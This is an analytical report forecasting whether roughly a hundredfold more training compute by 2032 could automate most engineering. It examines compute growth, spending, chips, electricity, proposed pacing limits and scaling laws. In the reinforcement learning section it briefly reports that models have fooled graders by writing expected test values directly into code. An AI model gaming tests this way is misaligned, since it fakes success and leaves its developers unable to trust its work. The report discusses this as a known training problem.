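# Would a hundredfold increase in training compute by 2032 automate most engineering work with current methods?

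## What does the claim say?

The claim is that training AI with about a hundred times more compute than in 2025, an amount companies might have by about 2032, would be enough for it to do most engineering work, without anyone first discovering a new way for machines to learn. The AI in question is large language models, which are programs that produce text and computer code one fragment at a time. Since 2019, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have made these models far more capable, partly with better methods and partly by using much more computation for training. Many software engineers now use them daily, and forecasters disagree about how much of an engineer's work the same approach can eventually take over.

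### Training compute, training and measurement

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb for the first stage of training is that compute is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Parameters here are the adjustable numbers the model uses to process each piece of text, and tokens are the words and word fragments it reads. A model with 100 billion such parameters that reads 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Ten times the parameters and ten times the text would increase compute a hundredfold.

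That first stage is pretraining. The model processes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training software then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Over trillions of repetitions, the model learns grammar, facts and programming languages, because all of these help it predict the next token.

Pretraining loss measures how wrong a model's guesses are on text it has not seen. For a single token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. If a sentence ends "the bridge crosses the river", a model that gives "river" a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 on that word, and a model that gives it a probability of one in a hundred has a loss of 4.6. Giving 50,000 tokens equal probability would result in a loss of 10.8. Pretraining loss,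 which researchers also call log-perplexity, is the average over a large body of text.

Post-training is everything developers do to the model after pretraining. They may fine-tune it on examples of good answers. For engineering, the more important method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a task, often many times, a grader checks the results, and the training software makes the model more likely to repeat the approaches that succeeded. The task, its tools and its grader together are called an environment. One environment might consist of a copy of a software project with a known bug, a command line where the model can edit files and run programs, and tests that pass only when the bug is fixed.

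Feedback is much scarcer in reinforcement learning than in pretraining. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, told Dwarkesh Patel in the podcast episode *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* (2025) that a model in pretraining gets some signal from every token, while in reinforcement learning the only signal may be whether it won the game. His colleague Sholto Douglas, who worked on reinforcement learning, added that models can fool the grader, and that some had worked out which values a test checks for and written them straight into the code. Developers have still scaled up reinforcement learning. It used a tiny fraction of training compute in 2024 and now uses more than half, according to *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours (updated October 2026). A count of training compute that covered only pretraining would therefore miss most of the total.

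Capability is harder to measure than the number of operations. A benchmark, a fixed set of test problems, is little help in comparing the best models once they solve nearly all of it. A capability index avoids this problem by combining results from many benchmarks into one score per model. Examples are the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, and Anthropic's own version of it. Suppose model A solves 90% of an easy test and 30% of a hard one, while model B takes only the hard test and solves 60%. The index estimates the tests' difficulty and the models' ability together, so B gets the higher score even though it never took the easy test.

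### The four premises

With these terms, the forecast comes down to four premises:

1. Training compute can grow about a hundredfold between 2025 and 2032.
2. Models keep getting more capable as their training compute grows.
3. Reinforcement learning on enough tasks turns that capability into engineering skill.
4. Most engineering consists of work that a model can learn in this way.

Compute has to grow about 1.9-fold a year to increase a hundredfold in seven years. An 80,000 Hours article put past growth at more than fourfold a year, a rate that would produce a hundredfold increase in under three and a half years. Compute could therefore reach the forecast level even if growth slowed markedly. It may slow, because the same article expects investment to run into bottlenecks around 2030.

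The effect of the extra compute is far less certain. *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, offers a speculative estimate in human terms. It uses effective compute, which counts gains from better algorithms as if they were extra hardware. Each tenfold increase might allow three times as many copies of an AI, each running 1.25 times as fast and ranking 20 times higher among human professionals. Two such increases would improve the rank 400 times, so an AI as good as the world's 100,000th best software engineer would become as good as the 250th. Even if the rank improved only fivefold each time, the same AI would reach 4,000th place, which is far above what most engineering jobs require. A more likely weakness is the assumption that a single rank can describe an engineer, since a model may write excellent code and still be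 poor at finding out what a customer needs.

The premise about reinforcement learning has a modest version and an ambitious one. In the modest version, developers notice a skill that models lack, build environments for it, add them to the next training run, and repeat this for as long as it is worthwhile. In the ambitious version, practice on a wide enough range of tasks carries over to work that no environment covers. Patel asked Douglas whether the modest version would mean a decade of grinding through one sub-skill after another. Douglas replied that developers can trade off paying people to build detailed feedback into a task against paying for compute to let the model keep trying until it succeeds.

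Douglas also expected carry-over to grow, based on the history of language models. When OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, models were good mainly at the tasks developers had fine-tuned them for. GPT-4, with far more compute and more varied training, did better than small specialized models at their own tasks. Douglas predicted that reinforcement learning would follow the same course. This is an argument by analogy, and the forecast depends on it more as it includes more kinds of engineering.

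Whether engineering can be learned this way depends heavily on how the work is graded. A computer can check in seconds whether code compiles and passes its tests, but finding out whether a design will still be easy to maintain in five years can take the full five years. 80,000 Hours named ill-defined, long-term work that is hard to check as the reason AI might become only a much better tool.

### Nesov's and Douglas's arguments

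Vladimir Nesov, who writes online about AI hardware and forecasting, gave an early version of the argument after OpenAI released o1, a model that had learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning. Nesov argued that an AI needs only to be a competent engineer to build its own successors. Evolution produced human minds without understanding them, and recent progress in AI has come largely from enlarging and refining known designs and testing what works. An AI could continue this work without the conceptual ability of a great mathematician, which its successors might acquire later. Nesov's argument was conditional on a few more years of scaling bringing current designs to the level of a competent engineer.

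By early 2026 Nesov had suggested a more specific route, through the routine part of AI research, which includes applying RLVR. In a discussion titled *Sparks of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement, or AI that makes better AI), Nesov argued that RLVR is the only current method that gives language models a wide variety of deep skills. Other ways of improving a model after its release, Nesov noted, show no immediate prospect of teaching it to play good chess. If models learned to run RLVR on their successors, they could keep adding skills without human help.

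Nesov supports the forecast more cautiously than this may suggest. In the same discussion, Nesov put the chance of artificial general intelligence at about 10% a year from 2027 to 2032, with even odds by 2032 or 2033, and linked those years to the rapid growth of compute. But most of that probability depended on breakthroughs nobody has yet made, or on scaling producing abilities nobody could have foreseen. Later in 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nesov thought developers were close to being able to teach that model any engineering-type skill, and that the first prototypes of AI that automates its own training were plausible in 2027. Nesov expected even such a system to learn slowly, because its deepest learning would happen only between model releases.

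Douglas made a bolder claim about jobs. In the May 2025 interview, Bricken argued that companies could automate white-collar work within five years even if AI research stalled, because data on such work is easy to collect and the work is so valuable. Douglas agreed, and told Patel that "the current suite of algorithms are sufficient to automate white collar work", provided developers have enough of the right kinds of data. The argument is that office salaries are so large that it would be worth paying to teach a model every task separately, by hand if necessary.

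Patel disputed this and asked what the data would look like, and whether somebody would have to record every office worker's screen. Douglas described several possibilities, including pretraining on "every screen in America", which would make a model competent enough to attempt long tasks. Long tasks often end in results that are easy to judge, such as whether a website works or whether people like it. Patel's deeper objection was that people improve on the job from a few corrections, while a model loses what it has picked up when the session ends. The missing ability is continual learning, which means lasting improvement from experience without a new training run. Douglas conceded that nobody had shown models learning from as few examples as people do, but he expected some learning on the job within a year or two.

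Douglas and Bricken know the methods first-hand, and they also work for a company that sells the results. They see data about the work as the main shortage, and they named no particular increase in compute. Nesov instead starts from compute and relies on automated RLVR to supply the tasks. The forecast of a hundredfold increase needs both compute and data, since a model without suitable environments would have nothing to practise on.

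### What would count as automating most engineering?

People who accept or reject the forecast may mean very different things by it. Even the original arguments differ on which engineering work they cover. Nesov was concerned with the specialised work of building AI systems. Douglas spoke of all white-collar work, which includes the calculations, drawings and specifications of civil and mechanical engineers but excludes inspecting a bridge or running a test rig. Software is the easiest case because the work is digital, examples are plentiful online and results can be checked quickly. In other fields, physical processes limit how quickly systems can improve. Douglas gave the example of biology, where improvement has to wait for cells to grow. Fatigue tests on aircraft parts cause similar delays.

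"Automate" can mean that an AI is able to do a task when somebody sets it up and checks the result. It can also mean that the AI does the task unsupervised, or that firms no longer employ anyone to do it. These may happen years apart. In 2025 Bricken told Patel that much of what held agents back was tooling, because an agent might need a graphics processor, or permissions narrow enough that it could not take over a whole computing cluster. More training compute does not determine who grants those permissions or who is responsible when the product fails.

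The meaning of "most" depends on the unit of measurement. If an engineer's day consists of eight tasks that take a quarter of an hour each and two that take three hours each, an AI that handles the eight short ones has automated 80% of the tasks but only 25% of the hours, and the job still needs an engineer. Counting lines of code can make automation look even more extensive. *RSI Is the New AGI* reported in 2026 that Claude, Anthropic's model, writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the preview release of its coding tool Claude Code. By that measure, most engineering work at Anthropic is already automated, although the company still employs engineers.

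The meaning of "current methods" could change the forecast more than any other term in the claim. On a strict reading, it means the methods of 2025 with no changes. A looser reading allows gradual improvements, such as better data and more efficient versions of the same designs, and excludes only new ways of learning, such as strong continual learning. In a separate essay, Redwood Research argued that the historical trend already includes a steady supply of new advances, and that progress would have slowed without them. A forecast that assumes fixed methods should therefore predict less progress than the past trend suggests.

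80,000 Hours estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance has fallen tenfold every two years. If these gains keep compounding at that rate, which some forecasters doubt, they would multiply to a factor of about 3,000 over seven years. A hundredfold increase in actual computation would then have the same effect as a 300,000-fold increase without those gains, which is about the size of the article's figure for the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

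The forecast is easiest to defend if it means that AI can do most of the separate tasks in software engineering, on request and under supervision, with refinements to current methods allowed. It is hardest to defend if it means that by 2032 firms will have stopped employing people for most engineering jobs, including physical ones, using only 2025 methods. Even with very capable AI, that might take longer, because companies reorganise slowly and test rigs take time to build. Evidence can do most to settle an intermediate question, which is whether refined versions of today's methods will let AI do the work that takes up most of software engineers' hours, with people setting the goals and seldom checking the steps, and whether the same could then happen to the desk work of other engineers.

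## Can training compute grow a hundredfold between 2025 and 2032?

Training compute can probably grow this much. The compute used in the largest training runs has recently grown much faster than the 1.9-fold a year that a hundredfold increase by 2032 requires. But most of that growth has come from companies spending several times more every two years, which they cannot do indefinitely. Better chips alone would raise compute only about tenfold by 2032. Reaching a hundredfold therefore depends on how long spending keeps rising and how much of the extra hardware companies use for training.

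### The starting point in 2025

AI companies rarely publish how much compute they use, so outsiders estimate it from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run, as Nesov did in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025). OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips, using about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 followed in 2024 on roughly 100,000 of the faster H100 chips. Nesov assumed that these ran for three and a half months at 40% of their top speed and arrived at about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The total could be twice as high if the companies stored each number in eight bits instead of sixteen, because the chips can then do about twice as many operations a second.

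The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of produced xAI's Grok 4 in 2025 and used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But the largest models have not always been the best. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimated that most of the leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute, or under about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Even in 2026, most of Anthropic's Claude models reportedly used less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

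The target varies by a factor of eight depending on the baseline. A hundred times the training compute of a typical leading model of 2025 is about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which companies could reach within a year or two. A hundred times Grok 4's compute is 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is stricter and the better test of the forecast. Nesov has since estimated that the big models of 2026 used about 10²⁷ FLOP, only twice as much as Grok 4.

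### Growth with and without more spending

Nesov's 2025 calculation separates the effects of spending and better hardware. The third point on the trend, after GPT-4 and the models of 2024, is a data centre in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 newer Nvidia chips in 2026. Nesov estimated that this site could train a model with about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The compute that a leading company could use to train one model therefore grew about 14-fold every two years from 2022 to 2026, or 3.7-fold a year.

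Only a small part of this growth came from cheaper compute. A system built from H100s cost about $45,000 per chip, including servers and networking. The newer system cost about $55,000 per chip, but each chip was two and a half times as fast. A dollar therefore bought about twice as much compute after two years, an improvement of 1.4-fold a year. The rest of the growth came from larger budgets. The 2024 systems cost $4–5 billion each, and Nesov put the Abilene hardware at $22–28 billion. At the same pace, a leading system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov thought $140 billion was borderline plausible and $770 billion was out of reach unless AI had become an enormous commercial success by then. Nesov later estimated that buildings, power and cooling would add $60 billion to the 2028 system.

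Once budgets stop growing, only the 1.4-fold yearly improvement remains. Suppose the fast pace lasts until 2028. Three fast years multiply compute by about 52 and the four slow years after them by 3.8, which makes about 200. Other end dates give very different results:

| Fast growth ends in | Increase from 2025 to 2032 |
|---|---|
| 2026 | 28-fold |
| 2027 | 75-fold |
| 2028 | 200-fold |
| 2029 | 540-fold |

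For training compute to grow a hundredfold by 2032, the fast pace has to last a little over two and a quarter years from the 2025 baseline.

The total also depends on the slow rate. A commenter on Nesov's post estimated that rate from chip supply instead of prices. If factories produce 1.3 times as much silicon each year and each unit becomes 1.2 times as powerful, compute grows about 1.56-fold a year without any increase in the share used for training. At that rate, even if the fast growth ended in 2027, the total would reach about 130-fold by 2032. Nesov accepted a similar long-run average but expected investment to crash in the early 2030s before recovering, so growth could be slowest just before 2032. Chip makers could also cut their profit margins if demand weakened. Nesov calculated that this could reduce the cost of a system by at most 60%, a one-time 2.5-fold gain that would raise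 the 75-fold case to nearly 190-fold.

### Higher projections from Nesov and Epoch AI

Nesov's more recent figures are higher than those in this worked example. They rise from about 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026, on a system that draws 300 megawatts, to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2031, on one that draws 10 gigawatts (GW). Compute would grow 200-fold in five years and reach four times the strict target a year early.

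Nesov revised the estimates partly because reinforcement learning had worked better than expected, making the products valuable enough for AI companies to reach yearly revenues of $100 billion before 2030, and perhaps far more. The other reason was Nvidia's Rubin chips, which arrived in 2026 and are 3.5 times as fast as the previous generation at eight-bit arithmetic but only 1.6 times as fast at sixteen-bit. Nesov inferred that developers can now train even the largest models in eight bits. Part of the projected growth therefore consists of less precise operations, which are worth as much as sixteen-bit operations only if models learn equally well with them.

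Nesov has also estimated the size of the largest practical model: 2 trillion parameters in 2025, 20 trillion in 2026, 200 trillion in 2028 and 2,000 trillion in 2032. These are total parameters. Large models now use only a small fraction of them for each token, and the usual formula for training compute includes only these active parameters. Nesov's typical big model of 2026 has 10 trillion parameters, of which 1 trillion are active. Total size depends mainly on how much memory engineers can connect closely enough for the chips to work as one machine. The first tenfold increase takes one year, the second takes two and the third takes four, so growth continues but slows.

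Epoch AI's 2025 report *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, reached a similar level by extending past trends. It projected that training compute would keep growing four- to fivefold a year and reach 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. The report describes this as a thousand times the compute of the leading models at the time, which implies a starting point of about 10²⁶ FLOP. The projected level is 200 times the training compute of Grok 4.

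Epoch AI disagreed with Nesov's 2025 essay mainly about money. Both estimated that a system near the end of the decade would cost around $200 billion. Nesov treated that as close to a ceiling, whereas Epoch AI argued that AI companies' revenue, which was then tripling every year, could justify the expense and that costs could keep rising two- to threefold a year. Epoch AI also expected individual runs to stay at around two months, because a company that trains for much longer risks finishing after a rival that started later with better chips and methods. Growth would then have to come from more and better chips. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI attributed about a third of the scaling since 2018 to longer runs and warned that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stopped getting longer.

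### Money

Spending in 2026 fits the fast path so far. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the other companies that run the largest data centres were on course to invest nearly $700 billion that year and still could not meet demand, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put all AI investment at close to $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's economic output.

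AI companies do not have to pay for all this in advance. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt that investors have since provided for that programme. In the largest deal, a company created for the purpose borrows $34.5 billion, buys Google's AI chips (TPUs) and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, guarantees most of the debt. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on the main guaranteed part and asked for 8.5% on the part without a guarantee, so they were willing to take Anthropic's credit risk for a higher return. Epoch AI concluded that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. However, the arrangement concentrates risk because Broadcom is guaranteeing purchases of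 its own products, and a fall in demand for AI would hurt the borrower and the guarantor at the same time.

Revenue has also grown very quickly, but unevenly. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (Fortune, November 2026) reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, up 47% from the second quarter, when revenue had risen 144%. The company had also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, equal to 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Those commitments make a sudden stop in 2027 less likely, unless revenue falls too far short for Anthropic to honour them.

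A leading company could afford a hundredfold training run well before 2032. Nesov's figures imply that 2 GW of Rubin systems, running for three and a half months at 40% of top speed, would do about 4 × 10²⁸ eight-bit operations, which is close to the strict target. At his estimate of about $12 billion a year per gigawatt, those systems would cost about $24 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists Anthropic's total spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of almost $40 billion a year, though Anthropic uses most of that for other purposes. The 10 GW system behind Nesov's 2031 estimate would cost about $120 billion a year, and affording it would require much more optimistic assumptions about revenue.

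### Chips and memory

Leading AI companies have been able to expand faster than the chip industry because they started with a small share of its output. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI compute, and OpenAI's compute was growing fourfold a year while the world's total tripled. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two companies that started with a 20% share and kept up those relative rates would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. From then on they could grow only as fast as the whole industry. For their compute to keep growing fourfold a year, total investment would have to more than double annually from a base of about $1 trillion.

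OpenAI's computing power could grow a hundredfold by the end of 2032 even if the global stock of AI chips grew more slowly than it has recently. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. A hundred times that would be 170 million, more than eight times the equivalent of all the AI chips sold by then. If OpenAI's share of the world total rose to a quarter, the world would need the equivalent of 680 million H100s by the end of 2032, so the global stock would have to grow about 1.65-fold a year. It grew 2.6-fold in the latest year that Epoch AI measured, and Broadcom's shipments of TPU computing power doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

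Construction times are a reason to expect slower growth later. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year between the decision to invest and the finished product. Companies can buy tens of thousands of chips in about six months, but a large data centre takes one to two years and a new chip factory four to five. Investors also want to see a return on one stage before they pay for the next, so longer projects delay later spending. Epoch AI calculated that these delays would push a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. Builders are sometimes faster, as xAI was when it finished a 100,000-chip data centre in 122 days. Chip factories are harder to speed up, and investors would probably need to commit to a new one by about 2027 for it to supply a training run in 2032.

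Memory is already scarce. AI chips need stacks of fast memory beside the processor, and a specialised step called packaging joins the two. In 2026 reports emerged that Nvidia might cut the memory on its next version of Rubin from 288 gigabytes per chip to 192. Nvidia also confirmed that it would link eight racks of these chips into one unit. Nesov estimates that such a unit would hold about 110 terabytes, compared with 14 to 20 for a single rack of the current generation, and that a few units together could run models of around 200 trillion parameters in 2028. The shortage makes large models more expensive and may delay some, but it doesn't much change the sequence of model sizes.

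### Electricity and local opposition

OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. The company expects to have more than 10 GW in 2027. Epoch AI estimated that if the current trend continued, a single training run would need about 10 GW by 2030, more than almost any power station produces. Developers could spread the run over several sites, as Google did for Gemini Ultra, and add off-grid power from gas generators or from solar panels with batteries.

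Forecasts of the total supply differ widely. Using figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Nesov estimated that the world will add about 45 GW of AI data centre capacity a year from 2027 to 2030, or about 180 GW in total, and that one AI company might have 40 GW by the end of that period. The International Energy Agency expects far less growth. *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (Asianet Newsable, November 2026) reports that the agency expects the electricity use of all data centres to double to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, with AI responsible for about three quarters of the increase. AI's share of the increase is equivalent to an average of about 43 GW over the year. Data centres do not always run at full capacity, but this cannot explain a fourfold difference. The agency says growth is limited by delays in grid connections and shortages of packaging,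 memory and power equipment, and notes that developers in Texas and Northern Virginia plan far more capacity than local grids can now support.

If the agency is right, no single company is likely to control 40 GW in 2030, and Nesov's 2031 estimate becomes doubtful. The hundredfold target would still be feasible, because a 2 GW system needs less than a twentieth of the electricity that the agency expects AI to add.

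Residents may object even where the grid has room. In November 2026, American voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres in ten states. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, November 2026) reported that the industry lost almost all of them. Such votes can delay projects or move them elsewhere, but they are less likely to stop a company that spreads its sites widely, as Anthropic has. Several developers are constructing the five data centres in its building programme in parallel, and together the five provide 1.43 GW.

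### Proposals to slow down

Companies or governments might also decide to train more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training runs. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei does not support a general pause.

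Delays of this length would have little effect on the forecast. When compute grows 1.4-fold a year, a 90-day delay reduces it by about 8%, and even at the fast pace the reduction is under 30%. The delays could add up if every new generation had to wait for the one before. Nesov expects they won't, because companies would keep building data centres in the meantime and start the next run with whatever hardware they had by then. On this view, pacing delays progress by a few months in total without changing its speed. A government that blocked a large run would be a much greater obstacle.

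Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI made a different proposal at the end of November 2026. They want AI companies to agree on a series of capability limits and to pass each one only after showing adequate safeguards, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026). They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, which falls as pretraining loss falls. Developers lower that loss partly by using more compute, so a strict limit could restrict pretraining directly. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that a perplexity limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning instead. Total training compute might then still grow a hundredfold, but with a larger share used for reinforcement learning. These are only proposals so far, and it is hard to estimate from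 the supply of chips or money how likely binding limits are before 2032.

### From a larger fleet to a larger training run

A company that owns or rents a hundred times more chips will not necessarily train a model with a hundred times more compute. In 2025 OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and serving users, according to Epoch AI. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released. At two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, final runs took 12% and 23% of R&D compute spending.

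If the 10% share still held in 2025, final training runs used about 5% of everything OpenAI spent on compute. With a fleet a hundred times larger, final runs would grow 400-fold if their share of total compute rose from 5% to 20%, but only 40-fold if it fell to 2%. Because the share starts low, companies could enlarge their training runs even after their fleets stop growing quickly.

Companies have a reason to use chips for serving customers instead of training models, because serving customers brings in money immediately. Prices for an hour of chip time rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, largely because of demand for AI that writes code and carries out long tasks. Epoch AI nevertheless expects the compute used for training and for serving users to grow at similar rates, because one can partly replace the other. Its evidence suggests that a company that uses about ten times as much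 compute in training can often use about a tenth as much per answer for the same performance. A company that neglected training would then pay more for every answer. This argument is persuasive, but it would weaken if models stopped improving with scale.

Reinforcement learning complicates the count further. Until late 2024, developers typically spent about a hundred times more compute on pretraining than on post-training. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute could then grow tenfold every four months, which would close the gap in eight months. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the whole training budget. It also uses chips less efficiently, because the model spends much of the time generating attempts one token at a time. If reinforcement learning is half as efficient as pretraining and takes half the chip time, the system does a quarter fewer operations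 than with pretraining alone. And if developers split a hundredfold larger total equally between the two, pretraining compute will be only about fifty times that of a 2025 model that used nearly all its compute for pretraining.

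## What does a hundredfold more pretraining compute buy?

With a hundred times more pretraining compute, developers could remove slightly more than half of the avoidable error in a model's predictions, if they split the compute well between a larger model and more text. Nobody can reliably predict how much engineering skill that reduction would add. The best evidence comes from the scores models reach after post-training at a known level of compute, and from loss figures that OpenAI and Anthropic released in late 2026. OpenAI's loss has fallen much faster in 2026 than before, but the company did not disclose the compute behind each model, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from scale.

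### A formula for pretraining loss

Researchers estimate the effect of more compute with scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a model's loss to the size of its training run. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and found that one formula described their losses well:

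L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. It is above zero because even a perfect predictor could not foresee some parts of language, such as the name a novelist will choose for a character. The other two terms make up the reducible loss. A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from the model being too small, and B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from training on too little text. A and B determine how large these terms are, and the exponents *a* and *b* determine how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that E is 1.69, A is 406.4, B is 410.7, *a* is 0.34 and *b* is 0.28.

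Compute is about 6 × N × D, so with a fixed budget a model that is 1% larger must train on about 1% less text. Making the model larger lowers the size term by *a* × 1%, and training on less text raises the text term by *b* × 1%. The best split between size and text is where these two changes cancel out, when *a* × A/Nᵃ equals *b* × B/Dᵇ. The two terms therefore keep the same ratio at every budget, and both shrink by the same factor as compute grows.

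If r is that fraction, shrinking the size term to r times its value takes a model r^(−1/a) times as large, and shrinking the text term by the same factor takes r^(−1/b) times as much text. Compute grows by the product of these two factors, so a hundredfold increase gives r = 100^(−ab/(a+b)). With the original exponents, ab/(a+b) is 0.154 and r is 0.49, so the reducible loss falls to about 49% of its value. The model becomes 8 times as large and trains on 12.5 times as much text.

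Epoch AI later recovered the underlying data from a graph in the paper and found that the published constants fit the data poorly. Its refit, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), put E at 1.82, A at 482, B at 2,085, *a* at 0.348 and *b* at 0.366. With these values, a hundredfold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss to about 44% of its original value, and the model and its training text each grow roughly tenfold. If developers spend half of the larger budget on reinforcement learning, pretraining compute grows only fiftyfold and the reducible loss falls to 50–55%.

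These figures come from a long extrapolation. Chinchilla, the model DeepMind trained to test the formula, used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The strict target for 2032, a hundred times the compute of Grok 4, is about 85,000 times Chinchilla's compute.

### From lower loss to better engineering

The improvement looks tiny in absolute terms. If compute is divided well between model size and training data, a hundredfold increase from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP lowers the total loss from 1.86 to 1.84 with Epoch AI's constants and from 1.78 to 1.73 with the original ones. The typical probability the model gives the correct next token rises by 3–4%.

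Small gains per token compound over long passages, because the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Over 1,000 tokens, even the smaller of the two gains makes the model more than 200 billion times as likely to produce exactly the right text. But an engineer rarely needs one exact text, because many different programs can do the same job. Most tokens in a program, such as closing brackets and repeated variable names, are also easy to predict. A poor choice of algorithm can ruin the program while adding almost nothing to the average loss over its tokens. The formula doesn't show whether a model has become better at such choices or merely better at guessing how programmers phrase their comments.

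Loss is still useful for comparing models before post-training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), called it an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Loss does not measure what reinforcement learning adds later. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) noted that this is why OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 could have almost the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

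### The comparison with GPT-3 and GPT-4

Compute alone produced only part of the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4, the step people often use to illustrate a hundredfold increase. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. GPT-4 used about 64 times as much compute, so the ratio is roughly right.

One reason is that OpenAI divided GPT-3's compute badly between model size and training text. The model was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, when the best ratio is closer to twenty. DeepMind later trained Chinchilla with the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, compared with Gopher's 60%. According to the scaling law, a well-divided run could have matched GPT-3's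 loss with between a third and two thirds of its compute, depending on the constants. If OpenAI divided GPT-4's compute well, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was equivalent to a 100-fold to 190-fold increase between well-divided runs.

Changes in method and data matter more, especially for engineering. When Chen and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the programming test HumanEval in 2021, GPT-3 solved none of its 164 problems. Codex, a 12-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had trained further on public code, solved 29% at the first attempt. It had a fifteenth of GPT-3's parameters, yet it closed much of the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, which solved 67%. GPT-4 also had extensive post-training to follow instructions, while the original GPT-3 only continued the text a user typed. The improvement people noticed in GPT-4 therefore reflects all these changes together.

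The next hundredfold also starts from a lower loss. With Epoch AI's constants, the reducible loss fell from 0.19 for GPT-3 to about 0.08 for a compute-optimal run of GPT-4's size, a drop of 0.11. A hundred times Grok 4's compute would lower it from 0.047 to 0.021, a drop of less than 0.03. The scaling law doesn't determine how these drops translate into skill. If skill depends on the fraction of reducible loss that training removes, the two steps are similar. If it depends on the absolute drop, the next step is worth about a quarter as much.

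### The supply of text

Training a model by the formula at 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would take 340 trillion tokens with Epoch AI's constants, or about 1,500 trillion with the original ones. Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public text written by people was about 300 trillion tokens (range 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion). They expected AI companies to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. The largest runs may already be close to that limit. Nesov's typical big model of 2026, with a trillion active parameters and 10²⁷ FLOP, would train on about 170 trillion tokens if all that compute went into pretraining.

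Developers who run out of text might still get most of the gain by making the model larger. The table shows how much reducible loss remains after a hundredfold increase in compute if text is limited and all the remaining compute goes into more parameters. The starting point is a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP with compute divided well between parameters and text.

| Text available | Original constants | Epoch AI's constants |
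|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 49% | 44% |
| 300 trillion tokens | 55% | 44% |
| 150 trillion tokens | 62% | 46% |

With Epoch AI's constants, the shortage hardly affects the loss. But the model would need 28 trillion active parameters if it trained on 300 trillion tokens, and 56 trillion if it trained on half as many. Models that large are within Nesov's estimates of the largest practical model in 2032, but each answer costs more as the number of active parameters rises. Reinforcement learning would also become more expensive, because the model has to generate many attempts at each task.

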